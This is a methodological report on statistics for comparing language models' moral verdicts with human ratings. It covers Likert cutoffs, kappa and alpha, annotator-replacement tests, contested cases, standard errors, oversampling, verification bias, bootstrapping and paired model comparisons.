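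Sampling error can also move a story across the 40% and 60% boundaries. If the public were evenly split on a story, a sample of 25 people would still give it a clear "yes" or "no" 23% of the time (calculated here). Nie and colleagues also report the average gap between the human and model probabilities of a "yes", which requires no boundary. This gap was slightly smaller for an early Claude model than for GPT-4 (0.29 against 0.31), although the Claude model matched fewer of the three-way verdicts. Both differences are small for 62 stories, and newer models have replaced these two, but the results show that sorting probabilities into verdicts can change which model ranks higher.

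Some researchers cut at the median so that about half the cases fall on each side, but this often fails when the scale has few points. The median human rating in the invented table is 2, with 35% of the vignettes above it and 60% at or above it. A median cut also makes the verdict on an act depend on the other acts in the sample. Lying to a friend might count as acceptable in a set full of murders and unacceptable in a set of minor discourtesies.

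A scale without a midpoint avoids the problem of neutral ratings. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, a study of human raters, used a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero, so participants had to call each act moral or immoral as well as say how strongly. The average rating was −2.00 for scenarios the researchers expected people to find immoral and 1.90 for those they expected people to find moral. The yes-or-no verdicts matched these expectations 93% and 88% of the time, respectively. The cut at zero is easy to defend because participants could see it, but someone who is neutral must still choose one or the other.

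### Averaging people before or after the cut

When several people rate each vignette, a researcher can average their ratings and apply a cutoff to the average, or apply the cutoff to each person's rating and take the majority verdict. These methods can disagree because averaging gives more influence to people with extreme ratings. Suppose five people rate a vignette 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, and ratings of 3 or higher count as acceptable. The average is 3.2, so averaging gives a verdict of acceptable, but the majority verdict is unacceptable. With an odd number of raters, applying the cutoff to the median rating always gives the majority verdict, because the median reaches the cutoff exactly when more than half of the ratings do.

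How researchers combine ratings can matter even if they never cut the scale. Doewes and colleagues trained programs to grade essays that two people had scored, and combined the two human scores by taking the higher one, the mean or the sum. For one essay question, a simple program had a quadratic kappa of 0.67 with the higher score, 0.66 with the mean and 0.74 with the sum. A common standard in that field requires 0.70, so the same method would pass with the sum but fail with the other two. Doubling every score can't change quadratic kappa, so the gap between the mean and the sum probably comes from rounding the means to whole numbers.

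A majority verdict also hides how divided people were. If 51% of people call an act acceptable and a model does so in 99% of its runs, the majority verdicts match. If 55% of people and 45% of runs call it acceptable, the majority verdicts differ, although the model is much closer to people. Russo and colleagues avoid this by asking the model about each dilemma as many times as there are human judgments and taking the difference between the two shares of "acceptable". In these examples the differences are 48 and 10 percentage points. This method treats a model's variation between runs as comparable to disagreement between people, which is debatable, but it takes into account how narrow the human majority is.

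### A model that is harsher throughout

A model can rank vignettes in the same order as people do and still disagree with them on every rating. Suppose people rate 100 vignettes, with 25 rated 2, 25 rated 3, 25 rated 4 and 25 rated 5, and a model rates each vignette one point lower.

| Measure (calculated here) | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Kappa, cut at 3 or at 4 | 0.50 |
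| Linear weighted kappa | 0.33 |
| Kappa, cut at 2 or at 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary kappa | −0.23 |
| Exact agreement | 0% |

These numbers are all correct, but they suit different purposes. The correlation suits a researcher who wants to know whether the model ranks acts by severity as people do, while exact agreement and the weighted kappas suit one who intends to use the model's ratings in place of people's. The simplest way to distinguish agreement on the ranking from agreement on the ratings themselves is to report the difference between the average ratings, which is one point here. If the researcher cuts the human ratings at 4 and the model's at 3, the verdicts match on all 100 vignettes. Cutting each set of ratings at its own median has the same effect, so it hides the model's harshness.

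Many studies of models' moral ratings report mainly a correlation. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone, and such a wide range raises any correlation. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compares models with average answers from international surveys, across 1,045 combinations of country and topic. It rescales one of its two model scores so that each model's lowest score is −1 and its highest is 1. Rescaling and correlation both remove any constant difference in harshness between a model and the public, so a high correlation can't show that the two would approve of the same things.

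Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people (Ohio State University, *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment*, 2026). The correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's on 52 of the situations. The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. If the ratings were turned into yes-or-no verdicts, this kind of exaggeration would cause few mismatches with a cutoff near the middle of the scale, except on neutral acts, but more with a cutoff near either end.

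One of the models also used only nine different scores for the 60 situations, and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. With nine scores, nearly seven situations share each score on average, so moving the cutoff slightly past a shared score would reverse the model's verdict on every situation with that score.

Some statistical methods estimate harshness directly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies one of these, Rasch measurement, to ratings of hateful comments, and treats each rater's severity as separate from the comments. Across 34 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability. The paper also reports average quadratic kappa between nine models and the median human rating, which ranged from 0.70 for whether a comment was hate speech to 0.92 for how respectful it was. A model's severity would matter most to a website that removes every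 comment above a fixed rating.

### When to cut, and what to report

Cutting a Likert scale into two verdicts is justified when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision, and the cut then goes where the decision changes. A moderator either removes a comment or leaves it up, so it doesn't matter whether a model rates the comment 4 or 5 if both ratings lead to removal. Asking people the yes-or-no question directly is better still, because they may not put the boundary where the researcher does.

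The wording of the scale can also justify a cut. If 1 means "not at all wrong", a cut at 2 separates acts that a person considers wrong to some degree from those they don't, while a cut at 3 has no such meaning.

When no decision or wording gives a reason to prefer one cut, the researcher can report them all. Readers need the full table of counts and, for each cut, the raw agreement, kappa, and the share of cases that people and the model each put on either side. Linear weighted kappa is a natural summary because it is the weighted average of those kappas. The difference between the average ratings shows whether the model is harsher or more lenient than people overall. Cicchetti and Fleiss found by simulation, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, that a test of whether weighted kappa is above zero should have at least about 2k² cases, where k is the number of scale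 points. That is 50 cases for a five-point scale, though a precise estimate of kappa may need many more.

If a study's main result relies on a cutoff, a measure without one can show whether the cutoff produced the result. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tested a prompt meant to make models reason more carefully about everyday dilemmas. They counted the expressions of uncertainty in each answer and treated an answer with none as a failure. The failure rate was 50% to 72% with an ordinary prompt and 1% to 24% with the new one. In principle, that drop could have come from answers gaining just one such expression. They therefore compared the full counts using Cliff's delta, the probability that an answer to the new prompt has a higher count than an answer to the ordinary one, minus the probability that it has a lower count. Delta was between 0.63 and 0.99, so the new prompt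 had raised the counts well beyond the cutoff.

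## Comparing the model with how well humans agree among themselves

A kappa of 0.4 between a model and people is hard to interpret unless we know how well people agree with one another. If two people also reach about 0.4 on the same cases, the model agrees with people as well as another person would, but if they reach 0.8, it does much worse. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured human agreement on 20 datasets and found alphas from 0.01, for judging which of two synthetic voices sounds more natural, to 0.90, for judging how lonely the writer of a text is. For the moral verdicts in Scruples, alpha was 0.38, far below the 0.67 that Krippendorff's rule requires even for tentative conclusions.

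The figure for human agreement should be based on the same cases, verdict categories and statistic as the model's. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's check of free-form replies, two people had a kappa of 0.57 with five categories and 0.76 with two. A model with a two-category kappa of 0.70 is below the matching human figure, but would look better than a person if compared with the five-category one. The cases may also differ, because a dataset's original paper may report human agreement on every case while a later study tests models only on the cases where people agreed.

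### The advantage of being scored against a majority

A common comparison favours the model even when both figures come from the same cases. It compares the model's agreement with the majority verdict to the agreement between two individual annotators. Suppose two verdicts are equally common, and three annotators are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases. The majority is wrong only when at least two annotators err, so it is right 97.2% of the time. A model that is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with the majority on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 88% of cases.

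| Comparison (calculated here) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 82% | 0.64 |
| Equally good model with the majority | 88% | 0.76 |
| One annotator with a majority that includes them | 91% | 0.82 |

Comparing the model's agreement with the majority to the 82% agreement between two annotators makes the model look better than a person when it is exactly as good. Agreement between two annotators is lower because both make errors, whereas the majority cancels out most individual errors. A model that was right on only 84% of cases would still reach 82% agreement with the majority. Scoring each annotator against the full majority instead favors the annotators, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority.

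In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the best model matched the majority on 88.9% of items, while annotators matched one another on 88.1%. Under the same assumptions, a person as good as those annotators would have matched the majority on about 93% (calculated here). Real annotators often make mistakes on the same difficult cases, which makes their majority less reliable and reduces the advantage of being compared with it rather than with another annotator.

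### Leaving out one annotator at a time

A fairer method leaves out one annotator, scores both that person and the model against the remaining annotators, and repeats this for each annotator. In the example above, the person and the model would each agree with the others 82% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. For verdicts, it works as follows.

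1. Leave out one annotator. For each case, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the model's verdict and the share who gave the verdict of the person left out.
2. Calculate the proportion of cases on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and the proportion on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's proportion, because human annotation costs more. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's proportion is higher than the result.
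4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose two annotators judge a post YTA, the third judges it NTA, and the model outputs YTA. When the third annotator is left out, the model matches both remaining annotators and the third matches neither, so the model scores higher. When either of the other two is left out, the remaining annotators disagree, so the model and the left-out annotator each match one of them and tie.

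Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 cases, with a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. At least one of their six models passed on nine of ten datasets. The margins are more lenient than they look, because ties keep the two proportions close together. With three annotators who are each right 90% of the time, and enough cases, a model would pass at a margin of 0.1 if it was right more than 77.5% of the time, and at 0.2 if it was right more than 65% of the time (calculated here). That may be acceptable for getting cheap labels, but a test of whether a model judges as well as people do should use a much smaller margin. At a margin of zero, however, a model that is only as good as people will usually fail, because the test requires it to be better.

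A dominant verdict causes problems for this comparison too. Calderon and colleagues point out that 89% of the majority ratings in one of their datasets were the top score, so a model that always gave that score would pass. Similarly, if 18% of AITA posts deserve YTA and annotators are right 90% of the time, a rater who always answers NTA scores only 0.06 below the person left out, within even the smallest recommended margin (calculated here). Calderon and colleagues address this by weighting each case by how rare its majority verdict is, so that each verdict counts equally. The gap then grows to 0.23, and the rater fails at all three margins.

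They rank models by averaging each model's proportions from step 2. They also prove that a model gets the best possible average by copying the majority verdict on every case. The test therefore favours a model that never sides with the minority, even on posts where the minority is almost half the annotators.

### Putting the model on the human panel

Another approach is to calculate alpha for the people alone and then again with the model as an extra rater. If alpha falls, the model agrees with people less well than they agree with one another. But on a large panel, one rater has little effect on alpha. A formula from Omar and colleagues gives the effect of replacing one person with a model that answers at random, using each verdict as often as people do. A human alpha of 0.38 would fall to 0.13 on a panel of three, but only to 0.35 on a panel of 30 (calculated here).

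Omar and colleagues therefore use small panels. Their test draws a random sample of cases, picks three human verdicts for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's. It compares alpha before and after, and repeats this hundreds of times. By default, the model passes if disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. Unlike Calderon and colleagues' test, this one does not require the same people to judge many cases, so it is suitable for Reddit threads.

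On Scruples, the 10% margin allows alpha to fall from 0.38 to about 0.32. With each of five proprietary models from Google and OpenAI, the average alpha was between 0.35 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.45 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). With each of six smaller open models, it was between 0.08 and 0.27, so none of those can have passed with the prompt used. The two lowest, 0.08 and 0.10, are worse than would result from random answers that used each label as often as people do, perhaps because those two models also used the labels at very different rates from people.

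Like raw accuracy, the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. It also provides little information when people barely agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was above 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

A rise in alpha is not always a good sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha on Scruples. This could mean that the model makes fewer careless mistakes than a typical commenter, or that it sides with the majority more consistently than any person would. For studies of how opinions vary, Omar and colleagues offer a second version of the test, which a model fails if it raises alpha too much.

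The test can also fail a model for representing a minority view. In simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer errors than the people did. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test within each group. They tried this on a dataset of judgments about whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when the panels came from all 123 annotators, but only one also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three all failed among Latinx annotators, but only narrowly, and a model that has to pass 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance.

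### Modelling the annotators' errors

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight and treats a vote of 3–2 like one of 5–0. Skorski and Landowska studied how well language models recognise moral foundations. Instead of a majority vote, they used a Bayesian version of the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each annotator's error rates and how likely each text is to express a foundation.

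Suppose 3% of Reddit comments express sanctity, and three annotators with the average error rates for sanctity (55.4% missed, 3.7% false alarms) read the same comment. If only one of them marks sanctity, the probability that it is present is 11%. If two do, it is 72% (both calculated here). A majority vote would record the first case as no and the second as yes, leaving out how uncertain each is.

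Skorski and Landowska then added each language model as one more annotator, estimated its error rates in the same way, and ranked it among the human annotators by balanced accuracy. Six trained coders labelled the Reddit comments. The published percentile ranks are all multiples of one-seventh, so this report could calculate how many of the six coders each model beat (in brackets).

| Reddit comments | Average coder | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
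|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 76% | 90% (6) | 90% (6) | 89% (6) |
| Fairness | 75% | 80% (5) | 73% (2) | 72% (2) |
| Loyalty | 71% | 86% (5) | 84% (5) | 83% (5) |
| Authority | 69% | 83% (6) | 83% (5) | 83% (6) |
| Sanctity | 70% | 91% (6) | 82% (6) | 87% (6) |
| Any of the five | 75% | 74% (3) | 68% (0) | 62% (0) |

Across all three collections, the models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the foundations present, compared with 52.7% for people, but raised more false alarms (16.1% compared with 10.1%). They do badly on "any of the five", probably because a false alarm about one foundation is enough to make a neutral comment count as moral.

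Claude beats all six coders in the table, but this ranking depends heavily on the choice of balanced accuracy. If 3% of comments express sanctity, the average coder labels about 95% of them all correctly and Claude about 91%, because Claude has more than twice as many false positives (calculated here). The model's own labels also help determine what counts as correct, which may matter on Reddit, where each comment has only three or four human labels. The method still assumes that every text has one true label and that annotators who depart from it are mistaken. That is reasonable for whether a comment appeals to sanctity, but less so for whether a narrator behaved badly.

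### Leaving out contested cases

Skorski and Landowska criticise an earlier study, which found language models better than people at this task, for using a strict majority rule that dropped the ambiguous texts. Studies of moral verdicts often drop contested cases too, which makes almost any rater look better.

In an invented set of 1,000 posts, people are nearly unanimous on 800, and 10% of those are judged YTA. They split almost evenly on the other 200, and half of those are judged YTA. A model matches the human verdict on 90% of the clear posts and 60% of the contested ones, and these rates are the same for YTA posts as for the rest.

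| (calculated here) | All 1,000 posts | 800 clear posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are YTA | 18% | 10% |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 90% |
| Raw agreement if always NTA | 82% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Alpha | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| AC1 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Dropping the contested posts raises every score, but it also increases the skew, because close votes can go either way while most clear ones favour the narrator. The model's lead over the constant verdict disappears. With a stronger skew, kappa could even fall, for example from 0.42 to 0.32 if only 3% of the clear posts were YTA.

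Dropping contested cases also raises agreement between people, because the remaining cases are those on which they agreed. Researchers who do this therefore need to recalculate human agreement on the remaining cases. It is more informative to keep both contested and uncontested cases and report the results for each separately.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) kept contested cases as a third verdict, as Nie and colleagues had done. They surveyed 132 people about 20 dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, and called a dilemma ambiguous if between 40% and 60% chose to break the moral rule. GPT-4o mini matched the three-way verdict on 65% of the dilemmas and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50%, a difference of three dilemmas. A useful baseline would be how often two random halves of the respondents reach the same verdict.

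### Comparing distributions of judgments

Researchers can compare how often people and a model give each verdict, instead of reducing human opinion to one verdict. Russo and colleagues did this in a study presented at the language technology conference EACL in 2026, using 1,618 retold AITA dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. They asked each of ten models, all since replaced by newer ones, for as many judgments as people had given. The average gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers ranged from 0.23 for OpenAI's o1 to 0.34 for DBRX. Drawing the answers from a mixture of all the models reduced the average gap to 0.22.

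The gap was small when at least 90% of people agreed, but it grew as consensus weakened, reaching about 0.30 for the mixture and 0.34 for the GPT models on the most evenly split dilemmas. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only where consensus is high. They do not report how far apart two groups of people would be, so the table gives this report's own estimates for a second group of 32 people and for two imaginary models, one that always gives the majority verdict and one that tosses a coin each time.

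| Share of people who agree | Always the majority verdict | Coin toss | Second group of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The models were much further from people than a second group of people would be. But a model that matched the majority on every dilemma would have an average gap of 0.25, the same as GPT-4o mini's, and its gap would also grow as consensus weakened. The growing gap therefore shows only that the models' answers are too one-sided, not that they go against the majority in contested cases. A coin toss would have nearly the same average gap, so the average alone cannot distinguish a model that always matches the majority from one that answers at random.

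Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by prompting the model, before each answer, with a random profile of moral values drawn according to how often people mention each value when discussing similar topics. The average gap fell from 22 to 8 percentage points, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. On the most contested dilemmas, they report a fall from 31 to 5 points. The 5-point gap is surprisingly low because, even if a model's chance of answering "acceptable" equalled the human share, 32 independent answers would miss an even split by about 7 points on average (calculated here).

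### When disagreement is legitimate

A low coefficient on contested moral questions may not mean anyone is wrong. If 60% of people answer YTA to a post and 40% answer NTA, two people chosen at random agree only 52% of the time, and no single verdict can match more than 60% of them. Calling the model mistaken because it sided with the 40% assumes that the majority is right. One option is to compare distributions of verdicts on such posts instead of scoring a single verdict. Another is to score the model separately against each group whose views matter.

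This is a good reply for a study of whether a model reflects the range of human opinion. It helps less with moral advice, because a person who asks once gets one answer. A model that condemned the narrator in 60% of its runs would match the distribution, but whether it condemned a given user would depend on luck. Russo and colleagues tried putting several perspectives into one answer. The 100 people who compared these answers with ordinary ones found them more pluralistic but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

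Scoring groups separately also requires choosing groups that differ. In the chatbot safety data, human alpha was 0.20 for all annotators together and between 0.14 and 0.25 within the 13 groups. Most of the disagreement was therefore within groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Some of it may have been carelessness, because varied labels alone are not enough to tell a minority view from noise, as Omar and colleagues note.

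## Choosing the sample, giving intervals and reporting the result

A kappa from a skewed sample can depend on a single case. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two people answered five yes-or-no questions about each of 100 AITA posts that a language model had reworded. The paper gives their agreement and how often each said yes, which is enough to calculate every count, as done here.

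| Question | Both yes | Only first rater yes | Only second rater yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core conflict preserved? | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined |
| Intended feature changed? | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0.00 |
| Text coherent? | 95 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.32 |
| Acceptable overall? | 94 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 94% | −0.02 |
| Unintended changes? | 1 | 18 | 7 | 74 | 75% | −0.04 |

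For both coherence and overall acceptability, the first rater said yes to 99 items and the second to 95. With these counts, kappa can take only two values. It is 0.32 if the one item the first rater rejected is among the five the second rejected, and −0.02 if it isn't.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the low values to the kappa paradox. That explanation is fair for the questions where almost every answer was yes, but less so for unintended changes. The two raters flagged 26 items between them and agreed on one, when about 1.5 agreements would be expected by chance. Kappa is low there because the raters disagreed about what counts as an unintended change.

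The paper also averages each coefficient over the questions, which gives 0.07 for kappa and 0.24 for alpha. Most of that difference comes from the first question, where neither rater ever said no. Both formulas then divide zero by zero, but the paper leaves kappa blank and enters alpha as 1.00. Without that entry, the average alpha is 0.05 (calculated here).

### The standard error of kappa

A *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate from one sample and the value that an unlimited supply of similar cases would give. A common short formula for kappa, which *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials* uses in a study of infant hearing tests, is

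SE = √(Po(1 − Po)/n) / (1 − Pe),

where n is the number of cases. Kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% interval. For the coherence question the standard error is 0.33, so the interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.97 and rules out almost nothing.

The short formula treats chance agreement as known, although it is also estimated from the sample. A longer formula, which Gwet reprints in his 2008 paper, accounts for this. The table applies both formulas to Li and colleagues' 813 posts, first with the actual mix of verdicts and then with 5% YTA and the same recalls (calculated for this report).

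| | 53% YTA | 5% YTA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of YTA posts | 431 | about 41 |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Standard error of kappa, short formula | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Standard error of kappa, longer formula | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Standard error of recall for YTA | 2.3 points | 7.5 points |
| Standard error of recall for NTA | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |

The total is 813 posts in both columns, but the estimates on the right are much less certain because only 41 of those posts are YTA. Nearly four-fifths of kappa's variance (the square of its standard error) at 5% YTA comes from those 41. Both their number and the share of them that the models identify vary by chance from sample to sample. Precision therefore depends more on the number of rare verdicts than on the total.

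Both formulas also assume that estimates of kappa are normally distributed around the true value. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, warn that such intervals become unreliable with two raters and fewer than 30 cases, or when agreement is above about 0.90. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives a similar warning about language model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In Gwet's simulation with 95% of cases positive, samples of 20 contained one negative case on average, and the longer formula's estimate of kappa's variance was about a fifth of the true value. With 100 cases, the estimate nearly matched the true variance.

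### Oversampling the rare verdict

Researchers who can choose their cases can include more of the rare verdict than would turn up naturally. Precision is a good reason to do this, provided they convert the results back to the natural mix. A teaching page, *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, recommends a balanced sample because skew lowers kappa, but that is a poor reason, since balancing the sample doesn't make the raters any better.

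1. Define the population, such as all AITA posts from one year, and find the share that people judged YTA.
2. Sort the posts by human verdict and draw at random within each group, for example 400 YTA and 400 NTA.
3. Calculate the model's recall for each verdict. Oversampling doesn't bias the recalls, because each one uses only posts with the same human verdict.
4. Rebuild the agreement table at the natural prevalence, p. The model and people both say YTA on a share p × (recall for YTA), the model wrongly condemns a share (1 − p) × (1 − recall for NTA), and the other two cells follow. Weighting each post by the number of posts in the population that it stands for gives the same table.
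5. Calculate accuracy, precision and kappa from the rebuilt table.

Without the fourth step, the precision of Li and colleagues' models for YTA would seem to be about 87%, but it is only 25% in a population where 5% of verdicts are YTA.

With 813 posts, half of them YTA, the standard error of kappa at a known natural prevalence of 5% would be 0.035 instead of 0.052. Making about a quarter of the posts YTA would lower it further, to 0.032, because an error in the recall for NTA affects 95% of the population, so many NTA posts are needed to estimate that recall precisely. For balanced accuracy, the best sample would be about 62% YTA (all calculated here).

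The same reasoning helps in planning the sample size. A researcher needs about 350 YTA posts to estimate a recall of 64% to within 5 percentage points either way, or about 90 to estimate it to within 10 points. At a natural prevalence of 5%, a researcher who doesn't oversample would need about 7,000 posts to find 350 YTA posts (calculated here).

If nobody knows how common YTA is in the population, the recalls can help to estimate it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction, which in the terms used here is

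prevalence = (model's YTA rate + recall for NTA − 1)/(recall for YTA + recall for NTA − 1).

If Li and colleagues' models condemned 12.7% of the narrators on a new forum, the estimated human rate would be (0.127 + 0.901 − 1)/0.541, or about 5%. This estimate is valid only if the models' recalls are the same on the new forum. The paper also proposes a way to allocate the human-labelled cases that narrows the interval around the estimate.

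### Selecting cases by the model's verdict

A researcher can't sort cases by human verdict before people have judged them. Sorting them by the model's verdict instead biases the recalls, a problem medical researchers call verification bias. Researchers may be tempted to do it anyway because posts that the model condemns are more likely to be YTA.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 diseased patients (91%) and clear 35 of 60 healthy ones (58%). But each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten patients. Scaling both groups up to their full size gives a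 recall of about 57% for diseased patients and 91% for healthy ones (calculated here). The scan is therefore better at clearing healthy patients than at detecting disease, although the biopsied patients alone suggest the opposite.

The corrected figures depend heavily on a few patients. If the biopsies had found three instead of five diseased patients with normal scans, the corrected recall for disease would be 69%, and with seven it would be 49% (calculated here). Corrected figures for moral verdicts would also depend on a few cases. Suppose 5% of posts are YTA and people judge 400 posts that Li and colleagues' models condemned and 400 that they cleared. The models' recall for YTA would appear to be about 92% instead of 64%, and the correction would depend on the eight or so YTA posts among those the models cleared (calculated here).

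*An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* describes the same bias in algorithms that search health records, and recommends defining the source population before applying the algorithm. Choosing cases by one system's output also affects the results of any other system tested on them. *Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder* compared a rule-based search with a language model on records chosen according to the result of the rule-based search. The precision of the rule-based search needed no correction, but its recall did, and every figure for the language model had to be weighted.

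It is safer to look for likely YTA posts with a signal that doesn't come from any model in the study, such as the top comment's label, then collect new human judgments and apply the weights. Kappa can also be estimated from weighted cells, and *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* develops such an estimate for samples from a fixed population.

Selection can distort results even when a study doesn't measure recall. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changes to the prompt on 1,200 posts and rewordings, chosen so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts to 300 of them. Verdicts that began as NAH or ESH flipped most often when the wording of a post changed (54.0% and 50.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for NTA), so the sample contains a much larger share of fragile verdicts than AITA does. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts on the sample's unaltered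 posts, whereas rewording changed 12.4% across all 2,939 dilemmas. Part of that gap may come from the difference between the samples.

### Bootstrapping over cases

The *bootstrap* avoids the formulas for the standard error. A researcher draws as many cases as there are in the sample, at random and with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher calculates kappa on this new sample, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If the sample was stratified, the researcher should draw separately within each verdict group and apply the same reweighting to each result.

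When cases are resampled to compute an interval, each case must keep all its verdicts. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated 81 combinations of sample size, number of raters, number of categories and strength of agreement. When whole cases were resampled, 95% intervals for Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Krippendorff's own procedure, implemented in a widely used add-on for SPSS and SAS, instead draws from the coincidence matrix and holds expected disagreement fixed. In simulations with 100 cases, its intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

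For language models, a "case" should usually be the original post plus all its rewordings and repeated runs. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* has 129,156 judgments of altered posts, but they come from 2,939 dilemmas. If a model gave the same verdict to all eleven rewordings of a post, the eleven verdicts would carry no more information than one. Counting them as eleven independent posts would make the standard error about 3.3 times (√11) too small.

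Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 3.05 times as large when he grouped questions by passage as when he treated them as independent.

Repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from a model's inconsistency. Miller works through a case where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two runs per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The gain is much smaller for a consistent model. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of dilemmas, so money would be better spent on new dilemmas than on more runs.

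Bootstrapping can't make up for missing cases. When judging whether the rewordings were acceptable overall, the two raters never rejected the same item. No resample can contain such an item, so the bootstrap interval for kappa would lie entirely at or below zero. It would look precise, although one more item could have changed kappa considerably.

### The usual variance for Fleiss' kappa

Studies with several raters often report Fleiss' kappa with an interval from standard software. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, warns that the usual variance formula, from 1979, assumes no agreement beyond chance. It is therefore suitable for testing whether kappa is zero, but not for estimating the precision of a kappa of 0.56. In his simulation with seven raters and five categories, intervals from this formula contained the true value only 56–60% of the time. SPSS used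 the formula when Gwet wrote, and Vanbelle and colleagues list Stata and an R package among the software whose standard errors are valid only for testing zero agreement.

With two verdicts, the 1979 formula reduces to 2/(n × r × (r − 1)) (calculated here), where r is the number of raters. This doesn't depend on which verdicts the raters give, so the standard error is the same however much they agree.

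Gwet's replacement gives each case a value such that kappa is the average of these values, and then calculates the standard error as for any average. For case i, let aᵢ be the share of rater pairs that agree. Let eᵢ be the overall verdict rates averaged over the verdicts that the raters gave to that case. The value is

vᵢ = [aᵢ − Pe − 2(1 − κ)(eᵢ − Pe)]/(1 − Pe),

and the standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √n. The invented set of ten posts judged by five models, where Fleiss' kappa was 0.56, shows how much this matters. The 1979 formula gives a standard error of 0.10 and Gwet's gives 0.24 (calculated here). About 60% of the squared deviations behind the 0.24 come from the one post that all five models condemned.

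### Comparing models on the same cases

Two models tested on the same posts tend to find the same ones hard, and a comparison should use this. Suppose model A matches people on 672 of 800 posts (84%) and model B on 648 (81%). Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples gives a difference of 3 points, with an interval from about −0.7 to 6.7. But suppose the models' results differ on only 64 posts, with A right on 44 of them and B on 20. The other 736 posts say nothing about which model is better. The standard error of the difference is then

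√(44 + 20 − (44 − 20)²/800)/800 = 0.0099,

and the interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.9 points (calculated here). Miller calls this reduction "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison in general.

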